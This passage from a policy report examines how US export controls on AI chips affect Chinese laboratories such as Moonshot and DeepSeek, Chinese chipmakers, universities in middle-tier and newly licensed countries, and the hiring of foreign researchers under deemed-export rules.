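Moonshot has more to lose because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations said Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute. The person said data centres in China could not make up the difference, and estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

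This is the most specific estimate of a delay at a Chinese laboratory, but it is a worst-case forecast. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that BIS will consider licences for foreign data centres case by case, and that those that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Moonshot has also looked for compute in Europe. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects the effect to vary by developer because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, who train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

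Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* thought Moonshot's K3 model underscored the limits of US chip controls. K3 does show that the rules in force before November 2026 did not prevent a Chinese company from training a model close to the frontier. But Moonshot depends on rented chips, and if it trained K3 largely on rented Nvidia chips, the model is not evidence that a laboratory can do without them.

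### What DeepSeek V3 cost

People on both sides of the debate cite an earlier model, DeepSeek V3, which the company published in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

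DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, so the run would have taken about 57 days. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months after V3. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4.5 took 86 million H100-hours, about 31 times as many chip-hours as V3.

The $5.576 million figure covers only part of what it cost DeepSeek to develop the model. The technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of running the model for users. Because it is based on a rental price, it is a poor guide to how much money a company needs to buy and install 2,048 chips.

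Disclosures from other companies give a rough idea of how much DeepSeek spent on experiments besides its final run. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, it spent between $25 million and $58 million in total on research and development compute. That is still small by American standards, but roughly four to ten times the widely quoted cost of its final run.

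Critics of the controls cite DeepSeek V3 because a company with a modest number of weakened chips produced a strong model at low cost. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the October 2022 rule. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers made up for some of the lost speed by carefully scheduling the traffic between chips and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and are faster to process.

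Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's use of the H800. Nvidia could legally sell the chip to China for about a year, until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, so they see DeepSeek V3 as evidence of what a good laboratory could do with chips that the first rule failed to cover. They argue that the final training run was cheap partly because DeepSeek had enough chips to experiment beforehand, and that a stricter rule would have left it with fewer.

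Both arguments are reasonable but incomplete. DeepSeek V3 is good evidence that the October 2022 rule did not stop efficient training, but it is not much help in judging the effects of tighter limits. Efficiency also did not close the gap, since CAISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek's next major version was eight months behind.

A similar case came a month before DeepSeek V3. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) pointed out that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, which US companies could then sell to China without a licence. They argued that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. The H20 was slower than the usual H100 but had more memory (96 gigabytes rather than 80), and Tencent used established techniques to spread the model across many chips. But the paper compared Hunyuan-Large with other open-weight models, such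 as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best closed models of the time. It therefore shows that permitted chips were good enough to train a competitive open model, but not that they were good enough to train a frontier model.

### Have the limits helped Chinese chipmakers?

Some critics argue that the limits have backfired by creating a market for Chinese chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese companies had 41% of that market, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, and Huawei made about half of their sales. Another manufacturer, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026.

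A rising market share can exaggerate this progress, because Chinese companies would gain share even with flat production if Nvidia sold less. Production is a better measure, and it still seems to be fairly low. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories hoped to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. (A wafer is a disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips.)

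The main obstacle is another set of export limits, on the equipment for making chips. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each. This makes it harder for Huawei to supply the customers it gains from the limits on AI chips.

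Individual Chinese chips are also well behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 is roughly 17 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT on 4-bit numbers in training and has about five times the memory speed. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system. According to Chan, these systems perform well but use more electricity than American ones for the same work, so replacing Nvidia's chips takes more power as well as more factories.

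In 2014 the Chinese government set a goal of leading all major parts of the chip industry by 2030, so some of the industry's recent growth in China would have happened without US controls. Chan thinks the controls sped it up, first those on Huawei under the first Trump administration and then those of 2022 and 2023. In Chan's view, the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chip development over the medium and long term. There is good evidence that policy and purchasing in China changed after the controls, but it is less clear how much sooner China will have competitive chips as a result.

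### What happened when the US allowed H200 sales?

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell H200-class chips to China and began to review applications case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Besides showing that US customers would not go short, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
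- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that military users and other forbidden parties do not get remote access.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this change could shrink the performance gap between chips under the controls and those outside them from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The estimate compares individual chips, but a laboratory's compute also depends on how many chips it receives.

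For months, China received very few H200s. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

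The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to H200 imports. CNA reported in November, citing anonymous sources, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models.

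Together, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about 1.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make in 2026. By holding back the Hong Kong chips, Beijing may have deprived Chinese laboratories of more compute that year than Huawei's newest chip could provide.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out, so you can't tell from it how many H200s Nvidia sold. It can't be the price of the whole stockpile in Hong Kong either, since that would be only $4,000 a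 chip.

Too few chips arrived after Washington relaxed its limits to show whether those limits were the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. If they were, relaxing them should have brought a jump in compute and, some months later, better models. The price of an H200 server tripled during the year in which Washington relaxed its policy, so US limits can't be the only cause of the current shortage.

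The limits may still be an indirect cause. Beijing says it is concerned about depending on American technology, and it has good reason to worry after four years of changing US rules and Nvidia's sudden withdrawal in November.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while bans push them to build their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks sales would help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. Huang's argument depends on China being willing to buy, but in 2026 the Chinese government let in only a small part of the chips its companies wanted. Sales might have worked better before the controls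 gave Beijing a reason to refuse them.

### Separating the limits from other causes

The measured gaps in capability cannot show how Chinese research would have developed without the limits. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap covers the period from 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. Even an earlier figure would not isolate the effect of the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within two months of the October 2022 rule and set off a race in which American companies could spend much more.

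Chinese laboratories have also had several ways to reduce the effect of the limits. According to Gupta and colleagues, they bought large numbers of chips whenever they expected a new restriction, so each rule took time to reduce the supply. Renting foreign data centres helped companies such as Moonshot until at least November 2026. Distillation may have helped too, although Moonshot denies that it explains K3's performance.

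Diversion adds an unknown number of chips. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would fill about 13 data centres of 750 chips each, and the median would fill nearly 190. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang, under questioning in Congress in December 2026, admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. His admission confirms that diversion happened but does little to narrow the estimate.

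No one can observe how AI research in China would have grown without the chip limits. Economists often handle this kind of problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a similar unaffected one. Here, they could compare research that needs a lot of compute with research that needs little, in China and elsewhere. Suppose that after 2022 the number of papers on training large models grew by 60% in China and 100% in other countries, while papers on other AI topics grew by 50% everywhere. The estimated effect of the limits would be a shortfall of 40 percentage points in the growth of China's papers on training large models.

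Such a study would face serious problems. Chips that don't go to China may go to researchers in the comparison countries, which would exaggerate the effect. Companies that train the largest models publish selectively, so a fall in papers could reflect secrecy. University researchers write many of the papers but use few chips, which could hide a large effect on companies. The capability estimates have no such comparison group, so they can show how far behind Chinese models are but not why.

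The best evidence of a slowdown therefore comes from how laboratories behave when they run short of chips. They pay high prices for them, rent them abroad and, in Moonshot's case, expect to release models half as often without them. So the limits have likely delayed the largest training runs. The full gap of roughly seven months probably overstates the delay, because a lack of capital would have kept Chinese laboratories behind anyway. But the delay could also be longer than the gap, since without the limits they might have taken the lead.

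The gap also hasn't grown steadily since 2023. If the limits had slowed the growth of Chinese compute every year, the lag would probably have lengthened, unless Chinese laboratories kept finding more ways to compensate. Renting and distillation may have allowed them to do so. The United States is now restricting renting, and American companies are obstructing distillation. Chan told VOA in December 2026 that the gap was likely to widen in the near term.

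### A turn towards efficiency and Chinese hardware

The limits have probably changed what Chinese researchers work on. Chan describes efficiency as much more central to research in Chinese laboratories than in American ones, largely out of necessity. Several of the methods they favour reduce the number of calculations or the amount of memory a model needs:

- Mixture-of-experts models divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each piece of text, so a very large model needs no more arithmetic than a much smaller one.
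- Sparse attention, which DeepSeek developed and Z.ai adopted, lets a model compare each word with a selection of the earlier words instead of all of them.
- Quantisation stores weights as less precise numbers. Moonshot trained one of its models to work with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones.

Western observers see the same tendency. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind says in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it did not have enough chips. Dylan Patel, head of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that a talented team made up for much of Moonshot's lack of compute. Days before K3's release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier.

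It is hard to know how much of this work is due to the limits. American laboratories also use mixture-of-experts models and low-precision numbers, and a Chinese start-up with little money would need to save compute under any export policy. Moonshot has not given up on scale, since K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Z.ai is pursuing both scale and efficiency. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which it says matches models three or four times as large.

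The move to Chinese hardware is easier to trace to the limits. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's alternative, and Z.ai is also working with Huawei to build systems around Ascend chips. Engineers who do this have less time for other research, and the work brings little benefit to a laboratory that can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. If the switch succeeds, later US limits will do less damage. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Until a laboratory trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, strong Chinese models will be weak evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

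### Serving users with fewer chips

A laboratory needs chips for a few months to train a model, and then for as long as people use the model. Somaia argues that a small laboratory can reduce the compute it needs to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one". Beijing's instruction to reserve H200s for training and run models on weaker Chinese chips reflects the same problem.

Chinese models often cost less than American ones, even though shortages should make them more expensive to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability, and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. K3's advantage is smaller. According to The Decoder, it costs an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.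 Low prices don't rule out a shortage, because a company may keep its price low and turn customers away.

Publishing the weights gives Chinese companies a partial way around the chip shortage, since other people then run the models on their own chips. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks a lack of compute for serving customers is about a quarter of the reason Chinese laboratories release strong models openly, and attributes the rest to the Chinese government's failure to see the risks. Chan emphasises a commercial motive, to win users around the world. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, have overtaken those of American ones. Many users abroad can run the models on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies cannot buy, so the shortage in China costs the developers revenue without keeping their models from these users.

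## Do the limits hold back research in countries they do not target?

The limits that would have affected the most researchers outside China never took effect. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the supply of AI chips to roughly 150 middle-tier countries, which were neither among 18 close allies nor under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed it. Claims about the rule's effect on research are therefore forecasts. Most date from early 2025, and many came from people who wanted their country moved to a less restricted tier.

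An unenforced rule can still do harm if it makes buyers postpone orders. For four months in 2025, universities and companies had to plan for caps due to begin on 15 May. But a few late orders would do much less harm than the three years of rationing that critics predicted.

The November 2026 rule is in force and requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. By early December it had applied for only about two weeks, so the evidence on its effects is also mostly predictions.

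### Switzerland's objection

The best-documented complaint came from Switzerland, which was in the middle tier while its neighbours France, Germany and Italy were among the 18 favoured countries. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that the categories were hard to understand. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* quotes him wondering whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development.

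Parmelin also argued that the rule would hurt the United States itself. ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal institute of technology, relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and he said its research leads to innovations that matter to the United States, according to the technology site Digitec. The Swiss economic affairs office opened talks with US officials to keep the rule from hindering research, Swissinfo reported.

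Researchers also worried that they could not plan without knowing whether suppliers would fill their orders. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute in Lausanne, said his colleagues were already working out how many chips they would need over the next five years.

The most widely quoted number came from *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, a paper by CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology. It put the country's quota for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP, or about 16,500 modern chips a year. CH++ calculated that if the 20 largest Swiss companies used 500 chips each, they would take 60% of a year's quota, leaving 40% for all other buyers, including universities and start-ups.

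The conversion is sound, since 790 million TPP is about 50,000 H100s over three years, or nearly 17,000 a year. (Swissinfo gave 16,500 as the total for all three years, but each chip would then need about three times the TPP of an H100.)

The 60% figure is much weaker, because the rule also let each buyer purchase about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. These purchases did not count towards the national cap, which is why Digitec described the limit as 50,000 chips plus additional smaller orders. Each of the 20 companies in the example could have bought its 500 chips without using any of the cap.

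### Which Swiss research would the caps have affected?

The table compares the limits with some actual and hypothetical purchases, all converted at the H100's rate.

| Purchase or limit | H100-equivalents | Million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight chips | 8 | 0.13 |
| One large company in CH++'s example | 500 | 7.9 |
| Licence-free allowance per buyer, per year | 1,700 | 26.9 |
| Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer | 10,752 | 170 |
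| Swiss cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 790 |

A university that used its full allowance could have bought more than 200 eight-chip servers every year. With 1,700 H100s running continuously, it could have repeated the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 project, including the experiments and failed runs, in about seven months. The caps therefore would not have restricted ordinary academic work, such as testing training methods, adapting existing models to medical images, or even training a mid-sized model from scratch.

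Alps, by contrast, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which includes an AI processor with about the same peak speed as an H100. A new machine of that size would have needed more than six times a buyer's annual allowance and over a fifth of the national cap.

But the centre that runs Alps had already installed those chips, and the cap applied only to new imports. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, the centre's associate director, told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for now. She thought lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032.

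The published cap ended in 2027, so the effect on that upgrade would have depended on what replaced it. Another cap of 790 million TPP could have been a serious obstacle, because a new machine with as many chips as Alps, each twice as fast, would have used 43% of it.

The caps would have been tightest for frontier model training. Epoch AI's low estimate for training GPT-4.5 is 40,000 H100s, or 80% of what Switzerland could have imported under the cap in three years. No Swiss university trains models on that scale, but a company that wanted to would have had to share the quota with the rest of the country or get special approval. CH++ noted that approval as a "national validated end user" could have raised the allocation to about 320,000 H100s by 2027, but that many organisations would find the security requirements hard to meet.

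The cap might also have affected some university researchers indirectly. A Swiss cloud company that rents chips to dozens of laboratories is a single buyer, so it would have used up its allowance much sooner than any of its customers would have used up theirs. Those customers could have rented chips in Germany or France instead, though perhaps not for work on confidential data such as patient records.

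The Swiss forecast of harm is therefore plausible for the next national supercomputer and for any attempt to build a frontier model. But the licence-free allowance was far more than a laboratory could use for most academic research.

### Poland and Israel

Poland was in the middle tier even though it belongs to NATO and the European Union. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured countries, so the rule would have set different limits within a single market. It would have affected Polish universities much as it affected Swiss ones, because the allowance applied to each buyer regardless of the country's size. The national cap would have mattered mainly to large data centres and companies building very large models.

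Digitec reported that officials in several middle-tier countries were annoyed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS dropped the tiered rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The November 2026 rule does not list Poland or Switzerland among the countries that need licences, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

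Israel was also outside the favoured group in 2025, but its current difficulty is in chip design. Most companies that design advanced chips pay a factory abroad to make them. Under the November 2026 rule, the factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Companies with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that do not already have approval.

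This could slow research on new AI chips, because design teams eventually have to test their work on real hardware. An Israeli start-up might wait months for a prototype that a similar German company could receive without a licence. The licence requirement does not affect an Israeli university that trains models on chips bought from Nvidia.

The new rule may also create some paperwork for research computing centres in Europe and elsewhere. A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, in case the centre is providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. If the centre does not explain, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. A university with fewer than 750 H100s could not exceed that threshold on its own, but networked centres that pool their computing are counted together.

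### How do licences compare with the other limits on universities?

Most university groups would run out of money long before they reached a cap of 1,700 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of its V3 model, running 1,700 H100s for a year would cost about $30 million. A group with $1 million a year for compute could keep 57 H100s running, about 3% of the cap.

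The US researchers CSET surveyed in 2022 were more concerned about talent and data than about compute, but they needed no export licence to buy chips. Researchers at universities in Malaysia or Brazil may well have smaller budgets, which would make money an even tighter limit for them.

A cap affects only buyers who reach it, but a licence requirement with no minimum quantity applies from the first chip. The delay and paperwork it causes may be almost as great for one server as for a hundred, so a university department buying one server may face more work per chip than a cloud company buying thousands of chips.

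If a server is useful for four years before newer chips make it outdated, waiting 38 days for a licence, the 2023 average for all kinds of goods, would use up less than 3% of that time, and waiting six months would use up an eighth. Either would be a smaller loss than a budget cut that halved the number of chips, although six months is a long time for a doctoral student with no other equipment. If BIS refused the licence, the laboratory could not get the server at all, however much money it had.

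### What changes for universities in the five countries?

Exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil previously needed no licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS added these countries to the licence requirement because it thinks chips are more likely to be diverted to China from there than from elsewhere. The requirement covers every kind of local buyer, including universities, and the public comment period does not delay it.

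The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, so it does not exempt universities. For the five countries, a single server with eight H100s needs a licence, and so does a transfer of covered chips within the country. A Malaysian company that wanted to donate its old H100s to a local university might therefore need US permission.

No general licence exemption remains for small orders. BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance along with its national caps, and most of the other exceptions do not apply to the five countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule is therefore stricter for a university in Singapore, which would not have needed a licence to order 100 H100s under the AI Diffusion Rule but needs one now. Very large buyers may be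 better off because the national caps are gone.

BIS will consider applications case by case, weighing US security and foreign policy, how well the buyer's country controls exports, and how closely that country works with BIS on enforcement. A university can do little about the last two factors. The review policy is also less favourable than the one for several groups of countries that already needed licences, and for the United Arab Emirates, where A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval. The requirement is too new to have its own average waiting time.

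A university that doesn't want to wait still has several options:

- It can keep using the chips it already has, since the new country requirement applies to exports and transfers after the rule took effect.
- It can rent from an American company's data centre in the same country. Chips for companies with US headquarters need no licence under the country requirement, provided the exporter files monthly reports.
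- It can rent from a data centre in a country that is not on the list.
- It can buy less powerful chips that fall outside the controls.

Renting chips would probably allow most short experiments to continue. It is less suitable for work on the hardware itself or on data that must stay on a university's own machines, and a group that uses its chips day and night may find it more expensive than buying. Renting from US companies could also become harder. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by President Trump about restricting those companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether the comments will lead to a policy.

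### Early reactions in Singapore and Malaysia

The closest thing to direct evidence on research comes from Singtel, a Singaporean telecommunications company whose computing service, RE:AI, mostly serves public bodies and research agencies. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Singtel said it expected the curbs to have minimal impact.

Singtel has a commercial reason to sound calm, but it also has a good practical one, because it had already installed chips for 4 of the service's planned 6 megawatts. Four megawatts can power roughly 2,900 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and cooling.

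The other 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,400 H100s, will follow, starting in the last quarter of Singtel's 2027 financial year. The company said it would work with the Singaporean government to get the necessary licences. Researchers who use RE:AI may therefore notice no effect at first but later have to wait for the expansion.

Ramkishen Rajan, a professor of public policy at the National University of Singapore, was more concerned. He expects companies to delay or redirect some orders in South-East Asia while they work out the licensing risk, and thinks they may reconsider a few projects. He also noted that two companies in the same building could face different rules because their headquarters are in different countries. By the same logic, a Singaporean university may find it easier to use an American company's chips than to buy its own.

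Singapore's government has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Ng (2026) quoted the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, using that phrase in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, the day after BIS released the rule. Teo has since discussed the restrictions with the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. Kevin Chen, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, finds the American responses promising so far. But Chen expects Congress to pass stricter chip laws (*Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*), so an arrangement that helps universities now may not last.

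In Malaysia, ministers have mostly tried to reassure data centre operators. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that the restrictions affected only the most advanced US chips and that projects should go ahead. His reassurance applies to laboratories that can use less powerful chips, but not to those that need H100s.

Johari also admitted that officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's AI chips and had asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. This could count against Malaysian applicants, since BIS considers how well a country controls its exports. A university with a harmless order might wait longer because its government cannot trace other buyers' orders.

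Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The US rule does nearly the opposite, exempting American companies from the licence requirement and applying it to everyone else. The requirement therefore covers Malaysian universities as well as the investors Anwar wants to protect.

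Forecasts of economic damage are weak evidence about research. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the curbs could, at worst, lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Universities buy too few chips to affect such a figure, so their research could suffer badly without changing it, or continue normally while investment fell.

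Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face the same licence requirement, but their researchers may have different alternatives. A university near a large American-owned data centre can rent computing there without sending its data abroad. In places with little American-owned computing capacity, researchers depend more on licences for local buyers or on renting in another country.

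## Do the limits keep research talent from crossing borders?

The chip limits have little direct effect on where AI researchers can work. The limits largely exempt foreign staff in the United States, and American companies can give researchers abroad remote access to chips in the United States. Researchers may still choose a country for its compute, but much of the measured change in migration and joint research between the United States and China began before the first broad limits in October 2022.

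### Hiring a foreign engineer in the United States

A company can make a deemed export by revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States, whether through a document, a conversation or a look at equipment, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). Suppose an engineer with Chinese citizenship joins an American chip company. The company would go through these steps:

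1. It identifies the technology the engineer will see and finds the matching entry on the control list.
2. It checks the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer with a US green card needs no licence. If the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen, the release counts as an export to Canada.
3. It checks whether sending the same technology to that country would require a licence. If not, the engineer can start work.
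4. Otherwise it applies to BIS, with a separate application for each person. The file includes a passport, visa and work permit, a description of the job, and a résumé that lists all degrees, jobs, publications and military service and explains any gaps.
5. If BIS approves, the company reports every year on the engineer's immigration and employment status until the engineer leaves or gets a green card.

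BIS's stated policy is to approve these applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. But each application must include a valid work permit, so a company may have to pay an engineer who can't do the job until the application is approved.

For AI chips, the process often ends at the third step, because eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation as it stood in June 2026, exempts deemed exports from the licence requirements for AI chips and their technology. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore work on AI chip designs that the company would need a licence to send to Shanghai, though older controls on chip technology can still apply to the engineer. BIS asked for public comments on deemed exports in October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

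The main exception for advanced chips is know-how for developing or producing gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel. Since September 2024, citizens of China, Russia and certain other countries have needed a licence to receive this know-how, but Indian citizens have not. The H100 uses an older type of transistor, but chipmakers are adopting the new one for their most advanced products, so the requirement may eventually affect more AI chip designers.

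BIS meant the exclusions in its 2024 rule to protect ongoing research, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024) says that Chinese engineers already employed by 6 September 2024 can work under a general licence, subject to reporting. The burden therefore falls mainly on people hired after that date.

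Most AI researchers never need this know-how. A student who trains a model on an H100 doesn't learn how to design or manufacture the chip. The export rules also exclude published material and, in general, fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. Under BIS's guidelines, foreign students may still need a licence if their research carries restrictions on publication or if they are on work placements.

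The October 2022 controls also restrict movement in the opposite direction, by requiring US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips. A Chinese engineer with a green card can work in California without a deemed-export licence, but this rule can prevent them from taking a job at a chip factory in Shanghai. The rule doesn't cover ordinary AI research at a Chinese company.

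### How often do licences get in the way of hiring?

Some American companies do report trouble. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, describes a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, in which 35% of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. Companies described rejections they considered unjustified, and said it was harder to recruit foreign nationals and to staff research or development projects.

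Only 31 companies took part in the survey, and 20 seem to have answered this question, so 35% would be seven companies. Even if those 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. Companies with complaints also had more reason to respond. Respondents came from manufacturing, energy and healthcare as well as technology, and the results don't show how many of the seven worked on chips. The survey is evidence that deemed-export licences sometimes make hiring harder, but it can't show that the AI chip limits do.

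The evidence on waiting times is better. According to official figures cited by Zheng, the average wait across all export licences was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, even though BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications. For an engineer hired for three years, 62 days is about 6% of the job. That is a modest loss if the engineer waits, but a candidate with another offer may not be willing to wait.

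A June 2026 control on AI models showed what can happen to research staff when they have no exemption. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts.

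Two weeks later, the department dropped the requirement on one model, Mythos 5, for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that the original order cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. A chip rule that broad could have stopped much of the industry's design work.

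### Do research offices abroad need chips nearby?

American companies often open research offices where the people they want to hire already live. Google has a large engineering centre in Zurich, Nvidia designs networking hardware in Israel, and Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Bangalore since 2005. Several companies have AI teams in Singapore. Microsoft opened an earlier laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

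An AI researcher in one of these offices rarely needs chips in the same building. The chips in a training cluster need fast connections to one another, but the researcher only sends instructions and reads results. A signal takes at least 0.14 seconds to travel through optical fibre from Singapore to California and back, which makes no practical difference to an experiment that runs for hours.

The November 2026 rule leaves this arrangement mostly unchanged. Its limit on remote access depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American company's researchers in Singapore can still use its data centres in the United States. They can also use chips located in Singapore, since the licence requirement for that country exempts recipients with US headquarters.

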